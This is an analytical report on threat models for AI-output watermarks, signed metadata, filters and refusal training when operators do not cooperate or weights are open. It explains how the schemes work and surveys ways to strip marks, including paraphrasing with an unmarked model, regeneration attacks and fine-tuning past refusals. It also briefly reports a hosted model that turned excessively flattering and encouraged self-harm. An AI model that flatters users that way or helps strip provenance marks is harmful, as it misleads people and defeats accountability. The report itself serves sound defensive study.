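# Threat models for generative-AI safety measures when operators do not cooperate or model weights are open

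## What does a threat model for a safety measure have to state?

The companies that build and run generative AI models use several measures to limit the harm that the models' text, images, audio and video can do. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content that a matching detector can find later. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin that travels with the file, usually in the C2PA format. Both are marks, which can help people find out where content came from but don't prevent anyone from making it. An output filter is a separate classifier that checks what the model has produced and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests.

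Each of these safety measures protects against some people and not others. A watermark may survive cropping and compression but still do nothing about someone whose software never adds it. So we can't say whether a measure works until someone writes down whom it is supposed to protect against. Security engineers call that written statement a threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define a threat model as the conditions under which a defence should hold and the precise guarantee it gives. They wrote about inputs that trick image classifiers, but their reasoning also applies to generative-AI safety measures. Without a threat model, a security claim tends to be either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the network. They ask for a threat model to state the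 adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For these measures, it also helps to split capabilities into access and budget, and to state what the measure protects and what would count as its failure.

A threat model has to state what the measure protects, which is not always obvious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to turn a line from a usage policy ("users may not use the model for cyber attacks") into a requirement on the safeguard ("it must prevent users from being able to"), and to state which threat actors they have in mind and what they assume about them. This kind of requirement suits filters and refusals, but a watermark doesn't prevent any use of the model, so its requirement has to be worded differently. The requirement also depends on the watermark's purpose, which may be to let strangers recognise machine-made content,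 to protect the provider's reputation, or both. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) is concerned with reputation. Its adversary commits forgery by making harmful content elsewhere and adding the provider's watermark so that the provider is blamed. A scheme that resists watermark removal may not resist forgery.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes query access from model control. An attacker with query access sends prompts and receives replies, sometimes with extras such as token probabilities. An attacker with model control can change the model's parameters. Downloadable weights give everyone model control, but NIST also lists public fine-tuning interfaces, which let customers retrain a model that stays on the provider's servers, so outsiders can sometimes do more than send prompts to a closed model.

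A threat model has to state what the adversary knows. The usual rule in security is Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the adversary knows exactly how the defence works and to keep only a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. *Reject and Report* (2026), a watermark design for image generators, follows the principle fairly closely. Its forger knows the whole construction and may have the image model's weights, but the owner keeps the key and one auxiliary network secret. A secret is harder to replace once it is tied to weights that people have already downloaded, because the developer can train a new key into the next version but the old copies keep the old key.

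Threat models for open weights differ most in the budget they assume the attacker has. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes an adversary with unrestricted access to the weights but limited compute, for example enough to fine-tune for 500 steps. It also assumes the adversary will not spend a significant fraction of what the model cost to pre-train, because for that money they could train their own without safeguards. This upper bound is sensible, but it is far above 500 steps, and the defender does not choose where in that range the attacker stops. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the defender commits to a fixed defence before release, and the attacker then looks at the released weights and picks a training budget in response. It recalls an older rule of thumb from research on attacks on machine learning, that there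 are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

Finally, a threat model has to define what counts as failure of the safety measure, because that definition can change the result of an experiment even when the model stays the same. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack on a model's refusals as successful only if the model then complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. Similarly, blurring an image so heavily that neither the detector can find the watermark nor a person can make out the picture should not count as successful removal. A forgery simply has to make the detector accept an image that the watermarked system never made.

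### One output, from training to detection

A threat model also has to state who is supposed to carry the measure out. NIST notes that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building, more so in generative AI than in older kinds of machine learning. Three roles are enough for this report. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The operator runs the model and controls the software around it. The user asks for the output and decides what to do with it. One company, or one person at home, can fill more than one role.

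The developer first trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it does its job. Refusal training comes late in this stage. The result is a file of weights, which can't generate anything without other software to run it. A language model turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and separate software, the sampler, picks one token and repeats the procedure. Most image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step. Software outside the weights supplies that noise. Many watermarks work during generation, by nudging the choice of tokens or planting a pattern in the starting noise.

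The filter then inspects the result. In post-processing, the operator's software resizes the image, saves it as a file, and may add a watermark to the finished pixels or attach signed metadata. The user publishes the file, usually on a platform that compresses it again and often strips its metadata. Finally, possibly months later, somebody with a detector (and the secret key, if the scheme needs one) checks for a mark.

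Under hosted access, where the user reaches the model through an app or an API (a programming interface for sending requests to someone else's server), the operator controls nearly all of the pipeline. The user only writes the prompt and receives the finished output. If the model is downloadable, the developer's control ends just after training. Whoever downloads the weights becomes the operator and can choose their own sampler, filter and post-processing. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains how this affects text watermarking. The provider of a closed model controls the sampling and uses a secret rule to favour certain tokens, but the user of an open model picks the sampling software and can leave the watermarking step out. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes watermarks of this type as belonging to closed models behind an API.

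After a release, only what training left in the weights remains of the developer's work, and the new operator can change that too, for example by further training. Changing a model's weights or internal activity to alter its behaviour is called tampering. Detection is the only step that does not move to the new operator. The developer can keep a detector indefinitely, but the detector can only find what an earlier step put in.

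### Three adversaries

The user of a hosted service has little more than query access. They want an output that the rules forbid, and they pursue it by trying prompts repeatedly and perhaps opening a second account. NIST calls this goal "misuse enablement". The operator sees every request and can refuse it, log it or close the account.

The removal attacker starts with a marked file and wants the detector to miss the mark. They may have had no part in generating the content and may never use the model. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, classifies such attackers partly by whether they have only watermarked images or also have clean images from the same model for comparison. The forger works with similar material. The forgeries that the design in *Reject and Report* addresses require only one watermarked image, which anyone can request from the service.

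A non-cooperative operator has no need to evade a filter or remove a watermark, because they never applied either. Threat models in the research literature often exclude this operator from the start, quite legitimately, which makes them easy to overlook. The randomised-key work on forgery, for instance, assumes a provider that is responsible, filters effectively and has full control over its model's deployment. A result can be excellent under those assumptions and still not apply to an operator who doesn't meet them. Likewise, a figure for how often a watermark survives compression is relevant only to attackers who try to remove one.

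Operators may fail to cooperate out of malice, indifference or concern about cost, and malice is probably not the most common reason. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image services and found signs of indifference. Popular models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source library that comes with a watermark, but the researchers could not find it in many services built on those models. Operators concerned about cost may also fear losing customers. Providers often want to offer images with no sign of their origin, and of the nine services that put a visible label on images, five let users remove it with a checkbox or a paid plan. Labelling only deepfakes would require an extra system to recognise them, which is a burden for a small firm.

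Some operators avoid safety measures deliberately. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, runs uncensored language models derived from Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines instead of buying from Western AI services, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. Making the measures cheaper or easier to install would not help with such an operator.

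None of this requires open weights. In 2025, before the European Union's marking rules applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined ten companies that served their own image models and found no machine-readable mark on the output of two, Craiyon and Leonardo.Ai. Closed models can also be stolen. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) considers an adversary who has the stolen weights of a proprietary model and generates text wherever they like, while the owner sees only the text. The owner is then in much the same position as if it had published the weights.

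### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters people can download, run and modify. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI is stricter. According to Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI*, it requires that anyone may use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. The weights alone are little help in studying how the system works, since they include neither the training data nor the code used to produce them.

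In May 2026 the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers wrote that the meaning of both terms "remains contested", and proposed a scale. RedMonk, an analyst firm, describes its four tiers: open source with open data, where everything is public; open source, which must include the full training code but may lack the data; open weights, with weights and code under an open-source licence; and weights available, where the licence restricts use. Press usage can differ from this scale. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* calls Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, an open-weights model. But companies that sell access to AI models and belong to a group earning over $20 million a year need a separate deal with Amazon, which would seem to make Ergo "weights available" by the G7's labels.

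In a threat model, whether people can download the weights matters much more than the licence, because an adversary may ignore the licence's use restrictions. "Open-weight" below therefore covers both of the lower tiers.

Developers have ordinary reasons to release weights. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* describes demand from businesses that want to stop sending their prompts and data to a model vendor. Amazon also gains customers for its cloud and chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons, wider research and the decentralisation of power. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier.

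The drawback is that a developer cannot undo a release of model weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* states that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

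### The running example

Suppose one person wants to damage a candidate shortly before an election. They need a fabricated photograph, say of the candidate accepting an envelope of cash, and a news story to go with it. They have four ways to get them.

1. A hosted app, whose operator marks and filters everything.
2. An API on which marking is optional. The provider runs the model, and the person writes a short script that sends the requests and decides whether to switch the mark on. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe invisible watermarks that providers offer in just this way, as a setting in the request.
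3. An unmodified open-weight model on the person's own computer. The refusal training is as the developer left it, and everything around the weights is up to the person.
4. A website that some third party runs on modified weights. Rijsbosch and colleagues found plenty of apps and sites that offer other companies' models, sometimes fine-tuned, under a name of their own and without disclosing what is underneath.

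| Step | 1. Hosted app | 2. API, marking optional | 3. Open weights at home | 4. Third party's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Later changes to the weights | Developer | Developer, and the person if the API offers fine-tuning | The person could make them, but does not | Third party |
| Sampler | App's operator | Provider; the person may adjust some settings | The person | Third party |
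| Output filter | App's operator | Provider | The person | Third party |
| Post-processing and marks | App's operator | The person decides | The person | Third party |
| Publication | The person, then a platform | The person, then a platform | The person, then a platform | The person, then a platform |
| Detection | Whoever holds the detector | Whoever holds the detector, if the person left the mark on | The developer, if the weights carry a mark | Whoever can detect a mark that the third party added or left in the weights |

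The person can use more than one column's setup, for example by having the hosted app write an innocuous-looking article and generating the photograph at home with a different model. The hosted app and the third party's site may look identical to the person, who has only query access in both. The difference is that the operator in the fourth setup has full control of the weights and may have no dealings with the developer.

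## How do watermarks and signed metadata work, and who has to apply them?

A text watermark relies on a language model often having more than one acceptable next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and most readers wouldn't mind which. The sampler normally uses a random number to choose, but a watermarking sampler uses a secret key and the previous few words instead. Someone with the key can later redo the calculation for each word and check whether the text matches the key more often than expected by chance.

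A text watermark consists entirely of word choices, so it survives copying and pasting. The operator's sampling software makes those choices, and the model's weights only supply the probabilities. Most image watermarks and all signed metadata also depend on the operator's software, but at other points in the pipeline.

### The green-list method

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the easiest method to follow. Before generating each new token, the operator's software takes four steps.

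1. It feeds the preceding token, and a secret key if the operator wants privacy, into a hash function. The result looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that result to divide the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is called γ (gamma).
3. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the model's raw score for every green token.
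4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and the model gives each a 50% probability, the chance of "overcast" rises to 88%. If the model gives 99% to a red token, the green alternatives only rise from 1% to about 7%, so the model usually still outputs the red token. The lists change with the preceding token, so no word is favoured everywhere.

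The detector needs the text, the hash function and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the two lists at each position and counts the green tokens. Suppose a text has T tokens, of which G are green. A writer who knew nothing of the lists would produce about γT green tokens, and the detector measures how far the text is from that number in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token passage would have 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A passage with 130 green tokens therefore has z = 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000, so the detector would report a watermark in this passage. In their test with 200-token passages and δ = 2, the average watermarked passage had 159.5 green tokens (z ≈ 8.4), and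 the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked passages.

If an operator runs the same model with an ordinary sampler, the software never builds the lists. About 100 of the 200 tokens will be green by chance, so z will be near 0, and between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. With the watermark, a 2,000-token text in which 65% of tokens are green, as in the example, reaches z ≈ 13.4, but with the ordinary sampler z stays near 0 at any length. A better detector would not help, because the text contains no watermark.

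### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which reduces quality somewhat. The companies that have deployed text watermarks mostly use distortion-free schemes, in which the key replaces only the randomness in choosing each token. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) defines "distortion-free" to mean that, averaged over all possible keys, each token has exactly the probability the model gave it.

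The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first such scheme in 2022, while working at OpenAI. The sampler uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a pseudo-random number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. If the model gives a candidate probability p, the sampler computes r^(1/p) and picks the token with the highest result. For example, suppose "grey" has probability 0.5 and r = 0.6, "overcast" has 0.3 and r = 0.9, and "windy" has 0.2 and r = 0.4. The results are 0.36, 0.70 and 0.01, so the sampler picks "overcast". Over many keys, it would still pick "grey" exactly half the time. The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and scores it as −ln(1 − r), which gives "overcast" a score of 2.3. The score averages 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the tokens the sampler picks tend to have a high r.

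*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The sampler draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, sometimes including the same token more than once. Each candidate gets a pseudo-random score, the g-value, computed from the key and the preceding tokens. Candidates with higher g-values advance, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. More rounds make a stronger mark. To check a text, the detector recomputes its tokens' g-values and averages them, and the average is higher in marked text.

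Tokens enter the tournament according to the model's probabilities, so an unlikely word rarely gets in. A token with 99% probability takes nearly every place and wins regardless of its g-value. SynthID-Text can also run in a second configuration that does distort the probabilities somewhat but gives a stronger signal.

If the key in a distortion-free scheme fully determined every choice, the same prompt would produce the same answer every time. Operators therefore mix in some fresh randomness, which weakens the mark. OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, lets the operator set how much of the text's unpredictability the key may use up. Xiang Li, who co-wrote its technical report, compares unpredictability to money to be budgeted (Desmarais, *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*). Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes another solution, a sampler called Keyrings that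 uses Aaronson's kind of draw but picks one of several sets of keys at random for each request. The matching detector, TextOrca, calculates how likely unmarked text would be to score as high as the text being checked. Mistral has computer-checked proofs of the method's guarantees.

SynthID-Text also does not watermark a token when the few tokens before it repeat an earlier sequence. The sampler makes an ordinary random choice instead, because the key would otherwise favour the same continuation again and distort the text as a whole. Repetitive text therefore carries less of the watermark.

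### Where the mark is weak

All of these methods work only where the model can choose between several suitable next words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", where "Mathematica" is the only right continuation, so the key can't affect the word. If Claude corrects only the grammar of an essay, only those few corrections can carry the watermark. The watermark is also sparser in code, which often has to be exact. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, and on code the detector did little better than chance. The watermark lowered code correctness by three points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. In prose, it affected quality no more than changing the sampler's random seed did.

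Longer passages are easier to detect for the same reason, since each free choice adds a little evidence. OpenAI's detector finds textGrain in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. The rates for mathematics are much lower. If the operator marked the fake news story from the running example and nobody edited it, the story would probably be long enough to detect, but its headline would be too short.

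These figures are for a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages. That rate is high for a detector that checks everything, since it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million human-written articles. Sander and colleagues at Meta allowed only 0.1% and still detected 89% of 200-token answers for both SynthID-Text and textGrain, and 91% for their own TextSeal2. Mistral reports 91–95% for its own scheme on 256-token outputs, also at 0.1%. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each report that their own scheme does at least as well as the rivals they tested, so I would give the ranking little weight.

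An operator can also weaken a mark unintentionally. Many operators speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The replacements are hard to watermark with the same key. In Meta's tests, speculative decoding reduced detection of SynthID-Text from 89% to 50% and of textGrain from 89% to 67%. Detection of TextSeal2, which was designed for this case, fell only to 89%. Changing the sampler's settings, which people do for many reasons unrelated to watermarks, can also weaken a mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the temperature, which controls how varied the output is, or either of two related settings.

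### Marks in images

Images have much more room than text for a hidden signal. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* notes that media files contain millions of bits, so small changes can go unnoticed. An operator can add the watermark before the model starts making the image or after it finishes.

The operator marks a finished image by running it through a separate program, usually a neural network that makes tiny changes to the pixels. A matching network reads the hidden message back. Developers train the pair to cope with ordinary damage such as compression. The message is often just a string of bits, but it can be a whole sentence. *Fast, Secure, and High-Capacity Image Watermarking with Autoencoded Text Vectors* (Evennou, Chappelier and Kijak, 2025) describes a system that compresses a sentence into 256 numbers, scrambles them with a secret rotation and embeds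 the result in the image.

A separate program adds the watermark after the image is generated, and it could mark an ordinary photograph in the same way. This step is easy to add to any image generator. It is also easy to leave out because the rest of the pipeline works just as well without it, which may be why Rijsbosch and colleagues so often failed to find the watermark that comes with popular open image models.

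The alternative is to mark a diffusion model's starting noise, a large set of random numbers that are each equally likely to be positive or negative. In a simple version, the key sets the sign of each number while its size stays random, so the noise looks ordinary to anyone without the key. The model then generates the image as usual, which spreads the pattern through the whole composition. To check an image, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the original noise, then counts how many signs match the key. It therefore needs both the key and a copy of the model, or something close to it.

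The green-list test works here too. Suppose the noise consists of 16,384 numbers and the estimate of it is so rough that only 60% of the signs match. Chance would give 8,192 matches, with a standard deviation of 64, and the image has about 9,830, so z ≈ 25.6. That is higher than a 200-token passage could score even if every token were green. But the watermark depends on the operator's software drawing the noise. If someone downloads the weights and starts from ordinary noise, about half the signs match and z is near 0 again.

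A developer can also try to train a watermark into the image model itself, as in the Stable Signature method, so the operator has no separate step to skip. A later section discusses whether such a mark lasts once others can change the weights.

### What a C2PA signature proves

Signed metadata is openly readable. Under the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the records are called Content Credentials. When the operator's software saves an image, it writes a short record with details such as the tool that made the image. It adds a hash of the image data, which works as a fingerprint, then signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that links the key to an organisation.

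Anyone can check the record with software that recomputes the image's fingerprint, compares it with the one in the record, and tests the signature with the public key in the certificate. The software also checks whether a trusted issuer provided the certificate. If every check passes, the holder of the private key signed this record for this image, and neither has changed since.

A signature doesn't make the record true, because an organisation can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. The record may also contain little information. Anthropic's credential, for example, records only that Claude made or processed the file, and contains nothing about the user.

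People can check a signature without a secret key, which is an advantage over most watermarks. The key that detects an ordinary text watermark would also help someone forge it, so companies usually keep the key private and let others submit text for checking. TextSeal2 offers a compromise by using two keys, so that the operator can publish one for a weaker public test and keep the other for full checks.

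Signed metadata can be lost because it is stored in the same file as the pixels but separately from them. Anthropic warns that converting the file to another format, saving it again or taking a screenshot can produce a copy without the record. The picture looks the same, but the checking software finds no signature and can't distinguish the file from one that never had a credential. If someone edits the pixels and keeps the record, the fingerprints no longer match and the check fails. In the running example, the fabricated photograph from the hosted app may lose its credential when a platform processes the upload, even if the person who posted it did nothing to remove it.

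### Who carries out each step

| Method | Who applies it, and when | Who holds the secret | What the operator has to do | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Operator, during sampling | Operator | Raise the scores of green tokens at every step | The text and the key |
| SynthID-Text | Operator, during sampling | Operator | Run the tournament for each token | The text and the key |
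| textGrain, Keyrings, TextSeal2 | Operator, during sampling | Operator, who may publish one TextSeal2 key | Replace the sampler's random draws with keyed ones | The text and the key |
| Image mark after generation | Operator, on the finished image | Operator or supplier of the watermarking program | Run every image through the program | The image, the matching detector and any key |
| Mark in the starting noise | Operator, before generation | Operator | Supply keyed noise | The image, the key and a copy of the model |
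| C2PA signature | Operator, when saving the file | Operator, for the private signing key | Get a certificate, then sign and attach the record | The file with its metadata intact |

In a hosted service, one company usually fills every operator role in the table. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model has to do all of that work, though others can supply the software. Google has done this for SynthID-Text, whose production version comes with Transformers, a popular library for running language models. It is an add-on that adjusts the model's scores before sampling, and an operator who wants the watermark must turn it on and choose keys.

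Most text watermarking schemes need the model's probabilities for the next token, which a company building an app on somebody else's hosted model typically doesn't get. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* presents a scheme that needs only the ability to request outputs, so a company willing to add its own watermark could do so even if the provider adds none.

### What companies have deployed

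Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, at first only in the app and on the website. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) found no reliable evidence of a watermark in the Gemini 1.5 API, consistent with Google's account.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic said that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark that users cannot turn off. It applies worldwide, in Anthropic's apps and API and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic has since added older models and now lists 19. The company also attaches C2PA credentials to supported files, but only on platforms that offer Claude's file-making features. Anyone can check those credentials, but the text detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and some businesses.

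The launch also showed why other operators might hesitate. Nemecek and colleagues write that users complained about code quality and surveillance, and that the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected over 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

OpenAI put off text watermarking in 2024, after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026, announced a phased approach that would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex inside the European Union, where the law now requires marking. API customers anywhere could turn on the watermark for some models, but it would stay off by default. OpenAI limited the text detector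 to approved researchers and expert organisations. It also plans to release textGrain as open source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated in the EU*.

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 images in 2024 and now also adds SynthID watermarks to its images. The two complement each other because outsiders can easily check the metadata, and the watermark remains when the metadata is gone.

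Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, published on December 2, 2026, describes different marking defaults for different products. In Mistral's app, Vibe, marking is always on, including for other developers' models that Mistral hosts there, but not for models that only read documents or transcribe speech. In the API and in Studio, Mistral's platform for developers, marking is off by default, and API customers have to ask for it in each request. Mistral explains that some customers may want to apply their own marks to the products they build. That is reasonable, but customers who don't think about marking will get unmarked output.

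The person in the running example can evade the watermark on Mistral's or OpenAI's API with no effort, by leaving the watermark setting at its default. On Claude's API, they would have to alter the finished article or use another service.

Mistral also lets customers who run its models on their own machines use the marking tools. They must set the watermark's secret values, sign files with their own certificate and keep the keys so that they can recognise old marks later. This keeps their secrets from the vendor, but a fact-checker who finds a suspicious article may need to know which of many operators to ask. In the summer of 2026, Mistral released open-source watermarking software, built with partners to add little delay when serving models. This gives operators who worry about cost one less reason not to use watermarking, though they still have to install and run the software.

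Outsiders have trouble confirming that an operator watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The test asked the model to copy a string of digits and then choose a word, because a watermark should make certain digits favour certain words. Ten versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1's output, although Anthropic states that the model is marked. One possible explanation is the rule that switches SynthID-Text off for repeated contexts. If the software counts the prompt as text it has already seen, copying digits from the prompt turns the watermark off at the point the test examines. Desyatirikov demonstrated this on a small open model, but Anthropic has not disclosed its settings, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude works that way.

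A redesigned test did find a pattern on Fable and none on two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the digits, and the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic marked the other two models, one of them showed a pattern of the same size without any refusals. This makes a watermark the more likely cause, but an unmarked open model produced an equally large pattern in a separate check. Someone who suspects that an operator has skipped the watermark would face the same difficulty and would need the operator's key or detector to find out.

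## What can a user remove or forge when the operator does mark the output?

Suppose the hosted app in the running example marks everything it makes. The person who wants to damage the candidate receives a fake news story with a watermark in its words, and a photograph with a watermark in its pixels and signed metadata in its file. The operator has no control over what the person then does with the story and the photograph.

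Metadata is the easiest mark to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it. Visible labels aren't much harder to remove. In 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three websites that offered to remove the logo from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2, and all three worked. Hidden watermarks take more effort to remove, and the amount depends on whether the person is only editing the content, is trying to remove the mark, or can also check the result with a detector.

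### Ordinary editing

The 200-token passage from the green-list example has 130 green tokens and z ≈ 4.2, just above the detector's threshold of 4. If an editor who doesn't know the key replaces 60% of the tokens, about 52 of the 80 that remain will be green, and about 60 of the 120 new ones will be green by chance. The total falls to about 112 and z to about 1.7, so the detector no longer flags the passage.

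This calculation is right if the green list stays the same throughout the text. In the method described earlier, each token's list depends on the token before it, so a surviving token counts as evidence only if its predecessor also survived. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the general rule. If an editor replaces a share s of the tokens at random, and the green list at each position depends on the previous h tokens, the watermark's average effect is multiplied by (1 − s)^(h+1). With s = 0.6 and h = 1, this factor is 0.16, so the 30 extra green tokens become about 5 and z is about 0.7.

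| Share of tokens replaced | z with one fixed green list | z if the list depends on 1 preceding token | z if it depends on 4 preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

SynthID-Text generally uses four preceding tokens. It scores them differently from a green list, but edits dilute its signal in the same way.

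This example starts close to the threshold, but many passages start higher. The average passage in the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues had z ≈ 8.4, and an editor would have to replace about 31% of its tokens at random to bring it below 4. Human edits also tend to cluster, which leaves whole sentences intact and lowers z less than the same number of scattered edits. Extra length raises z, but slowly. With h = 1, a text with 60% of its tokens replaced would need to be about 39 times as long to regain its original z.

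Delbianco and colleagues simulated a simple version of the tournament watermark, with a detector that could return "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". At 200 tokens, with 10% of them replaced, it recognised 24% of the marked texts and returned "inconclusive" for about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens it recognised 90%. They also tested a detector calibrated only on unedited text, a mistake a provider could easily make. When an editor had replaced 15% of the tokens, this detector returned "not supported" for at least 80% of the watermarked texts. The simulated word probabilities were artificial, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of that error.

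In tests on text from a real language model, the mark usually survived light edits. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms removed the SynthID-Text watermark in 3–11% of cases, and that grammatical errors became much more common once the changes went beyond about 15%. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing to some extent, but not a complete rewrite.

### Rewriting with an unmarked model

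Rewriting a text completely used to take a lot of work, but another language model can now do it in seconds. If that model has no watermark, its word choices don't depend on the first operator's key.

How often paraphrasing removes a watermark varies a lot between experiments. In *Vaporizer*, an automatic paraphraser removed SynthID-Text in only 14% of cases. Jovanović and colleagues found a rate above 90% with a different paraphraser, on texts of about 1,000 tokens, counting only rewrites that kept the meaning. Their detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of unmarked text, and a detector that strict is easier to evade. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports a result in between. With 1% false positives, detection of SynthID-Text dropped from 99.9% to 35% after paraphrasing. After translation into German or French, it dropped below 2%,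 close to the false-positive rate. The paper proposes a rival watermark, but its figures for SynthID-Text are consistent with the others.

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three watermarks by paraphrasing marked text with a small open-weight model. Of 200 paraphrases of passages that the detectors had recognised, 199 lost the mark. However, the detectors had missed 70–83% of the marked passages before any attack, so the 200 paraphrases came from at most 20 original texts. Tamim and Khan also summarise WaterPark, a much larger benchmark covering ten watermarks and twelve kinds of attack. In that benchmark, a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every watermark.

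Some of the weakness lies in the detectors. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and, at a 1% false-positive rate, detected only 39% of unedited 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of unedited 400-token ones. Sander and colleagues at Meta had detected 89% at 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues scored each text with a plain average, and a trained detector might have done better. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports a detector that found 84% of marked texts after one paraphrase, compared with 42% for the usual z-score. After eight paraphrases, the detector still found 64%, though by then the paraphrasing had badly damaged the text.

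An unmarked model therefore weakens the marks of every other service, and no hosted service can prevent this by improving its own compliance. If the person in the running example had only marked models to choose from, rewriting would replace one mark with another. A translation by Claude, for instance, carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word. But one unmarked model that writes acceptable prose is enough to remove the marks from all the other models' text by rewriting it, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without a mark.

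The person could also have the open model write the whole story, so there would be no mark to remove. Laundering makes sense when the hosted model is better at the difficult part, such as inventing convincing detail, and the open model only has to rephrase the result.

Similarly, many attacks on image watermarks have a generative model redraw an image's fine detail, where the watermark is, while keeping the scene. *MarkNull* (2026) reports an attack of this kind that removed SynthID-Image, the watermark Google uses for its generated images, from all 20 test images. The attack's creators ran the test themselves, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. The typical change was about 14 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. They consider this high quality, though a careful viewer comparing both versions might notice the difference. Another attack, UnMarker,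 doesn't require the attacker to know whether an image has a watermark, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*.

### The impossibility argument

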